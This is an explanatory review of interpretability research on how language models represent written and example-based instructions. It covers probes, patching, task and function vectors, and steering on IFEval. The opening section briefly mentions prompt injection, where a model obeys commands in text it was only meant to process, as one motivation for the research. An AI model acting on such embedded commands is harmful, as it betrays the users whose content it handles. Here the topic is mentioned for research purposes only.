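# Whether language models represent instructions as abstract rules separate from content

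## What it would mean for a rule to be separate from its content

A large language model receives its instructions and the material they apply to as one stream of text, with no separate input for rules, and produces a likely continuation. Take the request "List some facts about Lionel Messi. Format the output as JSON." (JSON is a data format that puts labelled fields between braces.) A human reader sees a topic, Messi, and a formatting rule that would apply equally well to facts about Mozart or volcanoes. A capable model will respond with Messi's birthplace and clubs in valid JSON. Where does the model represent the JSON rule between reading the request and writing the answer?

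A model told to answer in JSON might form an internal state that stands for that rule and stays the same whatever the answer is about. Or it might handle each combination of topic and format separately, with no internal state that corresponds to the rule alone. A rule that exists as a reusable state should carry over to topics it was never paired with in training, and engineers might be able to find it and monitor it. Whether the model has such a state also matters for prompt injection, in which a model follows a command in text it was only supposed to process, such as a web page it is summarising.

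A rule, in this sense, is what an instruction requires, regardless of its wording, and content is whatever the rule applies to. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo, Balachandran et al., 2025), the source of the Messi request, defines an instruction as a self-contained constraint on the output that a user can attach to many different base queries. This definition describes the text of a request and leaves open what happens inside the model. The distinction between rule and content is also not sharp. "List some facts about" is itself a rule, with Messi as its content, and "Do not include the word AI" is a rule that contains some content, the banned word. In practice, experimenters draw the line by choosing what to vary and what to hold fixed.

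### How a transformer carries a request

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how information moves through one. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something and adds the result to each vector. This running total is the token's residual stream. Some of the additions come from attention heads, which copy information from the residual streams of earlier tokens into the current one. Others come from feed-forward layers, which combine information already in a single token's stream and retrieve associated facts. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every possible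 next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Where a rule can be represented depends partly on the order of the prompt, because attention heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. In the Messi request the instruction comes second, so the residual stream at "Messi" is the same whether the next sentence asks for JSON, for Urdu or for nothing. The instruction can affect only its own tokens and later ones. If the instruction comes first, every token of the content can take on information about the rule. Even with the order fixed, the rule could be in several places. It could stay at the instruction's tokens, where attention heads would retrieve it each time the model writes a word. Or the heads could gather it into the last token of the prompt, which is where Stolfo and colleagues look for it.

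A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers train it further to follow instructions, producing a post-trained model. The ordinary documents used to train a base model already contain many instructions, along with what people did in response, so the model could represent a rule before it is trained to follow it.

Much of the research in this field uses two tools, linear probes and activation patching. A linear probe is a simple classifier. To build one, researchers record the model's vectors for many prompts, label each by whether it has some property, and fit weights *w* and an offset *b* so that *w·x + b* is positive when the vector *x* has the property and negative when it does not. The probe is a flat boundary between the two groups. Activation patching tests whether an internal value affects the model's output. Researchers run the model on two prompts and replace one internal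 value in the second run with the corresponding value from the first. Suppose they copy the last-token vector from the Messi request into a run on "Write a rubric for performance review of a software engineer". If the model now writes the rubric in JSON without facts about Messi, the vector carried the rule without the content. If facts about Messi start to appear, the vector carried the content as well.

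### Six claims in one

The claim that a model "represents the instruction" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the others.

In the least demanding sense, a rule is separate from its content if it is readable, meaning that a probe can tell prompts that ask for JSON from other prompts. The two kinds of prompt contain different words, so a probe that only detects the word "JSON" will pass this test.

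Only an intervention can settle whether a rule that can be read from a model's vectors also causes its behaviour. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a clear example from outside instruction following. Othello-GPT is a small transformer that learned the board game Othello purely from lists of moves. Linear probes could read the state of every square from its vectors with near-perfect accuracy, but this didn't show whether the model used that information. Researchers then altered the model's internal record of a disc, and the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. The equivalent test for instructions is steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream and check whether the model follows a rule that isn't in the prompt.

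A rule representation is content-independent if it is the same whether the request is about Messi or the software engineer. As a first check, Stolfo and colleagues compared last-token vectors in Phi-3, a small post-trained model. Two unrelated requests that both asked for an answer in Urdu had more similar vectors than a single request with and without that instruction. The effect was weaker for an instruction to put the answer in quotation marks, though pairs that shared the instruction were still clearly more alike than unrelated requests with no instruction. The vectors therefore share something across contents, but similarity alone cannot show whether this is the rule or, say, common wording near the end of the prompt.

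The representation of an abstract rule should also be form-independent, meaning that it stays the same however the rule is expressed. "Format the output as JSON", "Return a valid JSON object", the same sentence in Spanish, and three worked examples with JSON answers all convey one rule. A representation could stay the same across different content and still be tied to one phrasing, in which case it represents a sentence more than a rule.

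A model also needs to distinguish instructions to carry out from text to work on. In "Translate into French: Format the output as JSON", the last five words are content. A model that translates them correctly presumably represents their meaning, perhaps in much the same way as when a user gives them as an instruction. Something else in the model should mark whether to follow them or translate them. Without that mark, a model could pass every test for a content-independent, form-independent, causally active JSON rule and still follow the sentence it was meant to translate. Chat systems supply role tags, special tokens that show who is speaking, but these are part of the same input sequence as the rest of the text. Whether the model uses them to form the right mark is an empirical question.

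These claims each concern one rule. A sixth question is whether the model uses one mechanism for all rules. It could have separate states for JSON, for Urdu and for "at most three sentences" that share nothing, or it could also have a general signal that the output must meet some constraint.

### Two rules and two words

Content-independence has a precise geometric meaning, which a toy model with two-number vectors can show. The model has two rules, "give the antonym" and "translate", and two words as contents, "hot" and "big", so there are four states, one for each pairing of rule and word. In an additive code, each state is the sum of a part for the rule and a part for the word, whereas in a conjunctive code each state is specific to its pairing. Badre (2024), in the review *Cognitive Control*, uses "conjunctive" this way to describe representations in the human brain that bind goal, stimulus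 and response together, and contrasts them with compositional representations, whose parts recur across tasks.

| Code | hot, antonym | hot, translate | big, antonym | big, translate | Antonym minus translate, for "hot" | Antonym minus translate, for "big" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | (3,1) | (1,3) | (2,0) | (0,2) | (2,−2) | (2,−2) |
| Conjunctive | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,−1) | (−1,1) |

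In both codes, a probe trained only on "hot" learns to output "antonym" when the first number is larger than the second. For "big", the additive code gives (2,0) for antonym and (0,2) for translate, so the probe classifies both correctly. The conjunctive code gives (0,1) and (1,0), and the probe gets both wrong because the difference between the rules has the opposite sign from "hot". Steering also transfers between words only in the additive code, where adding (−2,2) to any antonym state produces the translate state for the same word. In the conjunctive code, the vector that turns antonym into translate for "hot" is (−1,1), and adding it to the antonym state for "big" gives (−1,2), a state the model never uses.

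This conjunctive code is an extreme case, since the rule cannot be read from it without knowing the word. The state (0,1) means "translate" for one word and "antonym" for the other. A code with more dimensions can be more misleading. Suppose each of the four pairings has its own coordinate, so that "hot, antonym" is (1,0,0,0) and "hot, translate" is (0,1,0,0). A probe trained on all four states reads the rule perfectly, but one trained only on "hot" learns nothing about the last two coordinates and performs at chance on "big". *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem using points at random positions in a space of three neurons. A linear classifier can separate these points by any grouping, yet one trained on only some conditions is at chance on the others. The paper therefore calls a variable abstract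 only if a classifier trained on some conditions also works on the rest. A probe's 99% score on new prompts about the same topics does not meet this standard, because no topics were held out of training.

Averaging over contents does not solve the problem either. If each pairing of rule and word has its own coordinate, averaging the rule difference over "hot" and "big" gives (½,−½,½,−½), which separates the rules for both words. It would fail on a third word, whose states lie along different coordinates. Any set of prompts yields an average, so the test is whether that average works on contents that were not used to compute it.

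Real networks fall between these cases. *How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) measures abstraction by α, the cosine between the difference vectors for two contents. It is 1 for the additive code above, 0 when each pairing has its own coordinate, and −1 for the reversing code. Under a symmetry assumption, each difference vector is the sum of a rule part, which is the same for both contents, and an interaction part, which changes sign with the content. If ν is the squared size of the interaction part divided by that of the rule part, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), so an interaction part about 58% as large as the rule part (ν = 1/3) brings α down to 0.5. The paper also shows how α affects a probe's error on new content. If the noise along the probe's direction is roughly bell-shaped with standard deviation σ, and the two rules' average states for the new content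 are a distance *d* apart, the error is about Φ(−α*d*/2σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When *d* = 4σ, the error is about 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0.

The formula assumes that the researcher re-centres the probe for each content. If the additive states are instead (3,0), (1,2), (2,1) and (0,3), in the same order as in the table, the rule difference is still (2,−2) for both words and α is still 1. But changing the word now moves the state along the same line as changing the rule, and the boundary halfway between the two "hot" states runs through (2,1), the antonym state for "big". A probe trained on "hot" would then have the right direction for "big" but the wrong threshold, so its failure on new content does not by itself prove that the code is conjunctive.

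Researchers have run the cross-condition test on language models, but with a rule that the model had to infer. In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave models nonsense words such as "baf" and "teq", asked them to answer "left" or "right", and reported a reward after each choice. Occasionally, without warning, every correct answer reversed. In some sessions, a model switched its answers to the other words too after a single error. In those sessions, its internal states had the parallel, transferable geometry of the additive code, mainly in the middle and upper layers. Training that pushed the upper layers towards this geometry made such sessions 2.7 times as common. Transformers can therefore represent a rule in this format, but this experiment doesn't show whether they do so for a written instruction like "Format the output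 as JSON".

### Representing a rule and computing with one

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2021) asks a related question about processes rather than states. He calls a computational step content-specific if it gives appropriate results only because of the particular contents at its input and output. The step directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is content-specific because it relies on the fact that dogs bark, so it gives no guidance about parrots. The inference from "All sparrows fly" and "Abe is a sparrow" to "Abe flies" is non-content-specific, because the same step works for robins or anything else. Shea proposes this distinction as a way to make the old contrast between rules and associations exact: a rule is a procedure that treats its inputs the same way whatever their values, and an association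 is a content-specific transition.

The distinction applies to patterns of activity that represent something. If it were applied to the underlying arithmetic, everything would count as a rule, because a network multiplies every input by its weights in the same way. Shea took the typical processing step in a basic deep network to be content-specific but noted signs of more general operations in transformers, such as components that attend to whatever word is the object of a sentence. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, adds the example of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern whatever it consists of, and argues that content-specificity in transformers is a matter of degree. This fits the finding that language models, like people, reason more accurately when the content of a problem is familiar and plausible,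 which would be unexpected if they applied rules of inference regardless of content.

Shea's question and the geometric one can have different answers for the same rule. Even if a model has a perfectly additive antonym vector, the step that vector triggers may be content-specific, since knowing that "hot" goes to "cold" doesn't help find the opposite of "big". In that case, the vector would only select which set of stored word pairs to use. Formatting text as JSON is closer to a rule in Shea's sense, because braces and quotation marks go around any content in the same way. A model can represent a rule independently of content and still rely heavily on memorised, piecemeal processing to apply it, so the representation doesn't guarantee that the model will handle an unusual word correctly.

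### The view that nothing stores the rule

A sceptic can accept most of this and still deny that the model represents the rule. On this view, the instruction and content form one long input. The instruction slightly changes how the model processes the content in many places, and these changes together produce the right output without any internal state that represents the rule. Shea describes GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in roughly this way, as a system that processes a few examples and a query as one long sequence.

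A successful probe does not prove that a model represents a rule separately from its content. Beckmann and Queloz report an objection based on the jet stream. A climate model has no variable for jet streams and does not represent them, yet a classifier with the right background knowledge could find them in its output. By the same reasoning, a decodable rule may be only a pattern that an observer can pick out. Beckmann and Queloz answer that, in the Othello case, the board state was linearly readable and, above all, altering it changed the model's moves. The same standard seems right for rules.

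The main argument against the rival view in its pure form is that it requires too many dispositions. Shea takes this argument from Charles Gallistel and Adam King, who point out that if a system has a separate disposition for every possible long input, the number of dispositions grows exponentially with the input's length. Storing every pairing of 25 format rules with 10,000 topics takes 250,000 entries, whereas storing the rules and topics separately takes 10,025 entries and a way to combine them. The argument is weaker than it first appears, because networks treat similar inputs alike and don't need a separate entry for each pair. Shea concedes that the success of transformers shows this style of computation can go further than Gallistel and King supposed.

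Some of the disagreement is about the format in which a model represents an instruction. A model's weights are the same for every prompt, so the fact that this prompt asks for JSON has to be somewhere in the activations, if only at the token "JSON". The view that rules are not separate from content therefore has to claim that this information never takes a form that later layers can use in the same way for all contents. If that is right, a vector from one request should fail, or work erratically, when researchers patch it into requests on new topics, and no small set of components should matter much more than the rest. The model has to combine rule and content before the output, since "cold" depends on both "antonym" and "hot", so a conjunctive code, which represents the two in combination, is to be expected in the last layers even if the rule was separate in earlier ones. The two formats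 can also exist side by side. Badre reviews recordings of human brain activity that contain both a context-independent code for the rule and a conjunctive code for the whole event, and the strength of the conjunctive code was among the best predictors of how fast people responded.

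## Task and function vectors extracted from worked examples

In 2023, two research groups independently found that a vector taken from prompts that demonstrate a rule can make a model apply the rule to new content. One group traced the vector to a small set of attention heads. Both findings count against the view that no part of the model stores the rule. The prompts gave only pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:", with no written instructions, so the model had to infer the rule. Researchers call this ability in-context learning.

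### Two ways to extract a rule

*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) proposed that a model handles a prompt of worked examples in two stages. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", early layers would turn the examples into a vector θ that stands for "give the colour". Later layers would then apply θ to the query, "Corn", so the examples would affect the output only through θ.

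A transformer doesn't enforce this division. Early layers can use the query while computing θ, and later layers can attend to the examples. Hendel and colleagues prevented both. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, "Plum", and saved the residual stream at the final arrow after a middle layer as θ, which could therefore contain nothing about corn. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's vector at the same layer with θ. If the model then answers "Yellow", it must have got the rule from θ, because θ is the only information from the examples in that run.

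They tested this on 18 simple rules, including next letter, French to English, singular to plural and country to capital, in seven models of 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched runs kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. Without examples or a patch, accuracy was 10–20%. They also built 50 vectors per rule in one model, using different examples and dummy queries, and the vectors for each rule formed a separate cluster.

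Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with a cruder version of the same idea. They averaged the last-token state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, over many antonym prompts. When they added this average to the model as it processed a new word without examples, it produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To get a cleaner vector, they looked for the components that put the rule into the last-token state. They considered only attention heads, because only these move information from the examples to the last token.

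For each rule, they collected prompts that the model answered correctly and recorded what every attention head added to the last token's residual stream. They then averaged each head's output over these prompts to get its mean output for the rule, *ā*. The example words and the query vary from prompt to prompt, so their individual effects tend to average out.

Next they made uninformative prompts by shuffling the outputs among the inputs, as in "hot: slow, fast: cold, good:". The layout and vocabulary stay the same, but the pairs no longer show a rule. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt *p̃*, replaced the output of a single head *a* with its mean *ā* from the intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer *y* rose. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

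CIE(*a* | *p̃*) = *f*(*p̃* | *a* := *ā*)[*y*] − *f*(*p̃*)[*y*]

Here *f*(*p̃*)[*y*] is the probability the model gives to *y* after the prompt *p̃*. If "bad" has a probability of 0.05 after the shuffled prompt and 0.08 once the head's output is replaced, the head's effect is 0.03. Todd and colleagues averaged this effect over prompts and rules and kept the heads with the largest averages, which were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. They used the same heads for every rule, and the function vector for a rule is the sum of these heads' mean outputs for that rule.

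Finally, they added the vector to the last token's residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six rules: antonym, capitalise, country to capital, English to French, present to past tense, and singular to plural. It includes only queries that the model gets right with ten intact examples, so the figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores.

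| Model | Query alone | Query alone, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

On 34 further rules, adding the vector to the query alone gave 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B. Choosing the heads made a large difference, since the averaged last-token state reached only 9.5% in GPT-J on the six rules. Shuffled examples still show the layout and the kind of word that belongs in the answer. With shuffled examples in the prompt, the vector restored about nine tenths of GPT-J's performance, compared with less than six tenths with the query alone, so the examples supply something that the vector alone does not.

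### Which claims the vectors support

These vectors cause behaviour, and they are largely content-independent, because they work on queries outside the prompts they came from. They also work in ordinary prose. After "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", GPT-J gave the antonym of x 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% with it. With the English-to-French vector, it sometimes went on to translate the rest of the sentence.

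The evidence that function vectors are independent of the prompt's form is weaker. When Todd and colleagues gave the model only the query, in 20 other prompt layouts, accuracy averaged 40.0% with the vector and 6.2% without it. But these layouts change the form only modestly, and *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors mix the rule with the format of the question. Written instructions also yield function vectors, but these may or may not be the same as the ones from worked examples.

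The same few attention heads serve many rules, so the model seems to use the same components to carry a separate state for each rule. Averaging over rules exaggerates this overlap somewhat, because it favours heads that are useful for many of them. But *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) ran the search separately for six rules in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and the same head ranked first for all six.

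The vector does not carry out the rule by itself. Todd and colleagues found that it has little effect when added in late layers, which suggests that the layers after it have to apply the rule. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared 12 rules in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors worked best for the rules that a model already handled well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. One method of building a vector for "name the category this belongs to" gave 90% accuracy in one model and 9% in another. Nadaf's test prompts name the rule, as in "The opposite of X is", so some of the vectors' success may come from reinforcing a rule already in the prompt. Still, the pattern is consistent with such a vector only selecting which stored word pairs to use.

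### The kind of answer and the rule

A function vector also carries information about the output vocabulary. Todd and colleagues converted vectors directly into words, the same way the model converts its final state. The singular-to-plural vector gave "cards", "stocks" and "helmets", and the capitals vector gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". To test whether the vectors contain more than such a list of words, they built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each original. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms and from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals. The word list therefore accounts for much of the capitals vector but little of the antonym vector. Nadaf found vectors with over 90% accuracy that decoded to incoherent words, so a monitor that decodes vectors this way would miss some rules.

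In a small enough model, a vector may carry only the kind of answer to give. When Adler and colleagues added a capitals vector to GPT-2 small, the model named a capital city in response to all 120 test queries, but almost never the right one.

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, separated task recognition from task learning in Llama 3 8B, using seven text-classification datasets. To label film reviews from examples, the model has to recognise that the permitted answers are "positive" and "negative" (task recognition) and learn which reviews get which label (task learning). They scored each attention head by how strongly its output points towards the label words as a group, and by how far it favours the correct label over the others. Removing the top 3% of heads on the first score cut the share of answers within the permitted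 set from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% on the second lowered accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still permitted labels.

Vectors made by summing the recognition heads' outputs restored classification accuracy without examples much better than vectors made from the learning heads. An extracted vector that succeeds on a sentiment test may thus carry mainly the list of permitted answers, with the model using its existing grasp of sentiment to choose among them. The learning heads gave the better vectors when the model had to write a positive or negative review, a task with no short list of answers. A classification score alone is therefore weak evidence that a vector holds the whole rule.

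The same caution applies to transfer between tasks. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train vectors that make a model perform a task. With a vector trained on one dataset with the labels "true" and "false", the model scored 46% on another dataset with the same labels and under 2% on five datasets with different answers. Since 46% is no better than guessing between two labels, the vector seems to have carried over the possible answers but not the rule for choosing between them.

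### Adding rules together

If rules have parts, their vectors might have parts as well. Todd and colleagues gave models lists of words and extracted vectors for three rules: copy the first item, copy the last item, and give the capital of the first item. They then computed

last-capital = last-copy + first-capital − first-copy

which should work if "which item" and "what to do with it" contribute separately, as in the additive code. In GPT-J, the computed vector gave the capital of the last country in 60% of cases. A vector extracted from examples of that rule managed 15%, and the model with ten examples in its prompt managed 32%. Computed vectors beat extracted ones for seven of eight such rules, but some of the scores were very low. The computed vector reached 7% for the antonym of the last word and 6% for its French translation. Trained vectors can also combine. Yang, Cho and colleagues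 added a vector for "English to French" to one for "masculine to feminine", and the sum turned "actor" into "actrice" and did the same for similar words more accurately than examples in the prompt did. Some rules are clearly built from reusable parts, but nobody has shown that this is general.

### When the vector forms, and for which rules

The 2023 papers took their vectors from the last token before the answer. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, also tested other tokens. They gave Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters examples in a question-and-answer layout and took vectors from the letters, colons and line breaks that every example shares. After one full example, linear probes on almost any of these tokens could identify which of 14 rules applied. But when the researchers patched the vectors into the matching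 tokens of a prompt without examples, only the colon just before the answer reliably made the model apply the rule. For most rules, patching the other tokens had almost no effect.

A rule can therefore be readable at a token where it has little effect on the model's behaviour. However, a vector from the colon after "Q" had some effect when the researchers moved it to the colon before the answer, so the difference is partly due to where the model can use the information.

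For 12 of the 14 rules, vectors improved along with the model's own accuracy as the prompt gained examples. The other two rules required counting the colours or fruits in a short list. With 32 examples, the models had become much better at counting, but vectors from those prompts recovered less than half of that accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that such rules need intermediate steps that a single vector cannot hold or restart. When the examples applied a different rule to each word of a list, the vector before the answer carried only the first rule. Vectors for later rules formed at the commas before their answers, but did not fully restore those rules by themselves.

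Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how the examples in a prompt form the function vector, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They extracted a vector for each example by restricting the last token's attention to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the full function vector, with an average R² of at least 0.875, and reproduced most of its effect on the model's answers. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) had conjectured that task vectors combine examples linearly. The weights depend on what the examples show. If some pairs fit both a letter-changing rule and plain copying, the heads attend more to the pairs that fit only one of them, especially when later examples can draw on earlier ones. The model appears to combine rough estimates of the rule from each example, giving more weight to the informative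 ones.

Most of these experiments use rules that map one word to another. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) uses a rule that depends on sentence structure. It tests for systematicity, the capacity that lets anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". In one task, GPT-J and Qwen3-4B had to find the negating word in a sentence. In the other, they had to find its scope, the part of the sentence that it negates, such as "call customer service often" in "I do not call customer service often".

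Vectors restored about 90% of performance on the first task in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, but only 0–50% on the second. Each model was tested only on sentences it had got right with ten examples, so inability to do the task does not explain the failure. The scope that the second task asks for is often several words long, which makes it harder for a vector to trigger. But GPT-J's vectors also did poorly when the answer was only the last word of the scope, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

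### Does the model normally use the vector?

A vector can trigger a task even if the model does not rely on that vector when it performs the task from examples. One of Hendel and colleagues' experiments comes close to showing that the model does rely on it. They gave a model examples of one rule and overwrote the last token's state with the vector for another. With past-tense examples in the prompt and the vector for "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of rules, it followed the vector 77% and 78% of the time. The later layers evidently depend more on the last token's state than on information taken directly from the examples. The intervention is also more natural than most, because the vector came from an ordinary run and was put back in the same place. But overwriting a state destroys whatever else the model had gathered there, so the test cannot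 show how much each source contributes in an undisturbed run.

Triggering a task with a vector is not enough to show that the model generates that vector itself. Yang, Cho and colleagues used an optimiser to train vectors that no prompt had produced. Adding these to the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B gave an average accuracy of 83.5% across seven datasets, against 37.8% for extracted task vectors and 37.3% for function vectors. Todd and colleagues had added function vectors at an earlier layer, which may account for some of the gap, but the trained vectors did better at every layer. When added at the fourth token of the prompt, the trained vectors reached 78.4% accuracy, while extracted vectors scored below 3%.

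Different sets of heads can yield working vectors for the same rule. Adler and colleagues found heads without patching. They predicted what each head would write at the final colon from its average attention over a large body of text, then ranked the heads by how far their actual output on the task's prompts departed from that prediction. This takes one run per prompt. Their top ten heads included four to seven of those found by Todd and colleagues' method in GPT-J, but only two or three in Gemma-2-2B, where their heads sat in earlier layers. Both sets still gave working vectors for several rules in Gemma-2-2B. For antonyms, the sum of the heads' outputs reached 79% with Adler's set and 57% with Todd's. For capitals, it reached 1% with Adler's set and 91% with Todd's. At least for antonyms, then, finding a set of heads whose output triggers the rule does not identify a unique place where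 the model stores it.

The best evidence that models normally use function vectors comes from removing the attention heads that produce them. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) identified these heads in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 26 tasks, and tested the effect of removing them on 19 other tasks. They replaced each head's output with its average over tasks, which removes task-specific information. Accuracy with ten examples fell substantially. Removing induction heads, once the leading explanation of in-context learning, reduced accuracy much less. In models above a billion parameters, it had about the same effect as removing random heads, provided the researchers spared heads that scored highly as both types. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

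So the model needs these heads, but it could need them for something other than the vector that researchers build from their outputs. In Pythia 2.8B, one of the 12 models, removing the heads hurt performance even though adding their summed output failed to restore the task. If a vector can trigger a task, the inference that the model normally uses that vector is safest for simple word-to-word rules in the larger models. In those cases, ordinary runs produce the vector, it can override the examples, and the model needs the heads that supply it. The inference fails for the counting rules in Li and colleagues' study. The models learned those rules from examples but formed no single vector that could restore most of that ability.

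## Vectors extracted from written instructions

Task vectors and function vectors come from worked examples, so they don't show whether a model forms a similar state when given a written instruction such as "Format the output as JSON". Stolfo and colleagues tested this by subtracting a model's state after a request from its state after the same request plus an instruction. They then added the difference to the model's state on requests that had no instruction.

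### Subtracting the request without its instruction

For each base query *i*, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi", they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, once without the instruction (*x*ᵢ) and once with it (*x*ᵢ⁺). The difference-in-means vector *v* is the average gap over *N* queries, and the steering direction *u* is the same vector scaled to length 1:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ⁺ − *x*ᵢ),  *u* = *v* / ‖*v*‖

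For a new query with state *x′*, they added *cu*, where

*c* = *z̄* − *x′·u*

and *z̄* is the average of *x*ᵢ⁺*·u* over the prompts that contained the instruction. After the addition, the state's component along *u* is exactly *z̄*, and its components in all other directions are unchanged. In effect, the intervention sets one coordinate to the value it normally has when the instruction is present. Stolfo and colleagues did this at a single layer, chosen on held-out queries, and at every token position.

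The experiments used four post-trained models: Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The test prompts came from IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in lower case, without commas or in Punjabi. With neither an instruction nor a vector, the models met the format rules about 10% of the time, as when an answer happened to contain no commas. The vector alone raised this to about 30%. A written instruction alone raised it to 60–90%, depending on the model, and adding the vector to the instruction helped noticeably in two of the four models.

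The vector lacks content because of how it is computed. Subtraction cancels whatever the two states share, including most of what the model holds about Messi, and averaging shrinks any part of the difference that is specific to one query. The evidence for an abstract rule is therefore the vector's transfer to new queries, shown by the rise from 10% to 30%. Vectors that make a model include a particular word also transferred, although each came from only 20 examples, whose queries need not be related to the word.

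### What the vector misses

Averaging can remove part of the rule along with the content. One IFEval instruction requires the model to end its response with a given sentence, which varies by prompt. The averaged vector cannot contain the right sentence for each prompt, and steering with it did little to make the model follow this rule.

Length limits pose a similar problem. Stolfo and colleagues made a single vector from instructions such as "The answer should be brief" and varied its weight, rather than computing a vector for each limit. In one example, raising the weight from 0 to 40 cut a film plot written by Phi-3 from 324 words to 23. The vector also helped the model keep to limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated the limit, but it only pushed towards brevity in general and did not specify a number.

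The clearest failure came when Stolfo and colleagues computed a vector from instructions not to use a certain word. When they projected it onto the model's vocabulary, it promoted that word. To ban a word, they had to subtract the vector for including it. The original vector evidently represented the word much more strongly than the prohibition. Other vectors also picked up associations. The JSON vector promoted "{" and "json", but the Urdu vector promoted "Islam" and "Pakistan". A difference vector contains the rule along with whatever else the instruction's text adds to the model's state.

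These gaps explain some of the shortfall against written instructions, but the comparison is uneven. A written instruction stays in the prompt, where attention heads in many layers can attend to it as the model generates each word, whereas the vector changes one direction at one layer. Where no layer improved compliance on the held-out queries, the researchers applied no vector. The difference between 30% and 60–90% therefore reflects both what the vector lacks and the limits of this kind of intervention.

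Vectors for two rules can work together to some extent. Phi-3 followed both a format rule and a length rule better when Stolfo and colleagues added both vectors, each at its own layer. They kept the vectors separate because earlier attempts to merge several steering vectors into one had mostly failed.

### The state at the end of an instruction

Stolfo and colleagues put the instruction after the query. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) put it first. They examined the instruction's last token, a full stop or colon, which the model processes before the query. They used the 1B and 7B sizes of OLMo-2, an open model family released at three training stages: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers (SFT), and a version trained further on preferences between answers (DPO).

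Four of the eight tasks form two pairs, and both tasks in a pair use the same queries. In one pair, the query is an adjective, and the task is to give either its comparative or its antonym. In the other, the query is an animal, and the task is either to name a typical colour or to answer whether the animal can fly. The remaining four tasks, from the BigBench benchmark, are judging the meaning of a metaphor, deciding whether an indirect reply means yes or no, counting objects, and picking out a sarcastic statement.

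Researchers first ran the model on the instruction and query and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. Then they ran it on a filler token followed by the query, and overwrote the filler's vector with the saved one at one layer or at two layers at once. They measured the gain in the correct answer's reciprocal rank, which is 1 if that answer is the most likely next token, ½ if it is second, and so on.

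Patching two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of patching each one alone. In the 1B base model, patching layers 4 and 8 raised the reciprocal rank on the flying task by 0.17, while no single layer raised it by more than about 0.05. Bigoulaeva and colleagues call such vectors superadditive and report that the pattern is statistically significant in every model and task. The individual figures are less uniform, though. For antonyms in the 1B SFT model, patching layer 3 alone raised the reciprocal rank by 0.14, as much as patching any pair.

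Reciprocal rank also exaggerates this kind of effect. Moving an answer from rank 100 to rank 50 adds 0.01, while moving it from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.5, so the second of two equally effective patches can raise the score far more than the first. But this can't fully explain the pattern, because the 7B models also showed it in the answer's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. Another reason may be that the query's tokens read from the filler's position at every layer. A patch at layer 4 gives that position the right state, but no instruction tokens precede the filler, so its later states may drift from those of a real instruction. A patch at layer 8 would correct them. If so, the model uses the instruction's state at several depths, and steering at one layer will underestimate what the model represents.

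Even the best patches had modest effects. The largest gain in reciprocal rank in the 1B models was 0.17, and on the BigBench tasks the gains were close to zero. The last token of an instruction encodes some of the rule, but the model probably also uses earlier instruction tokens.

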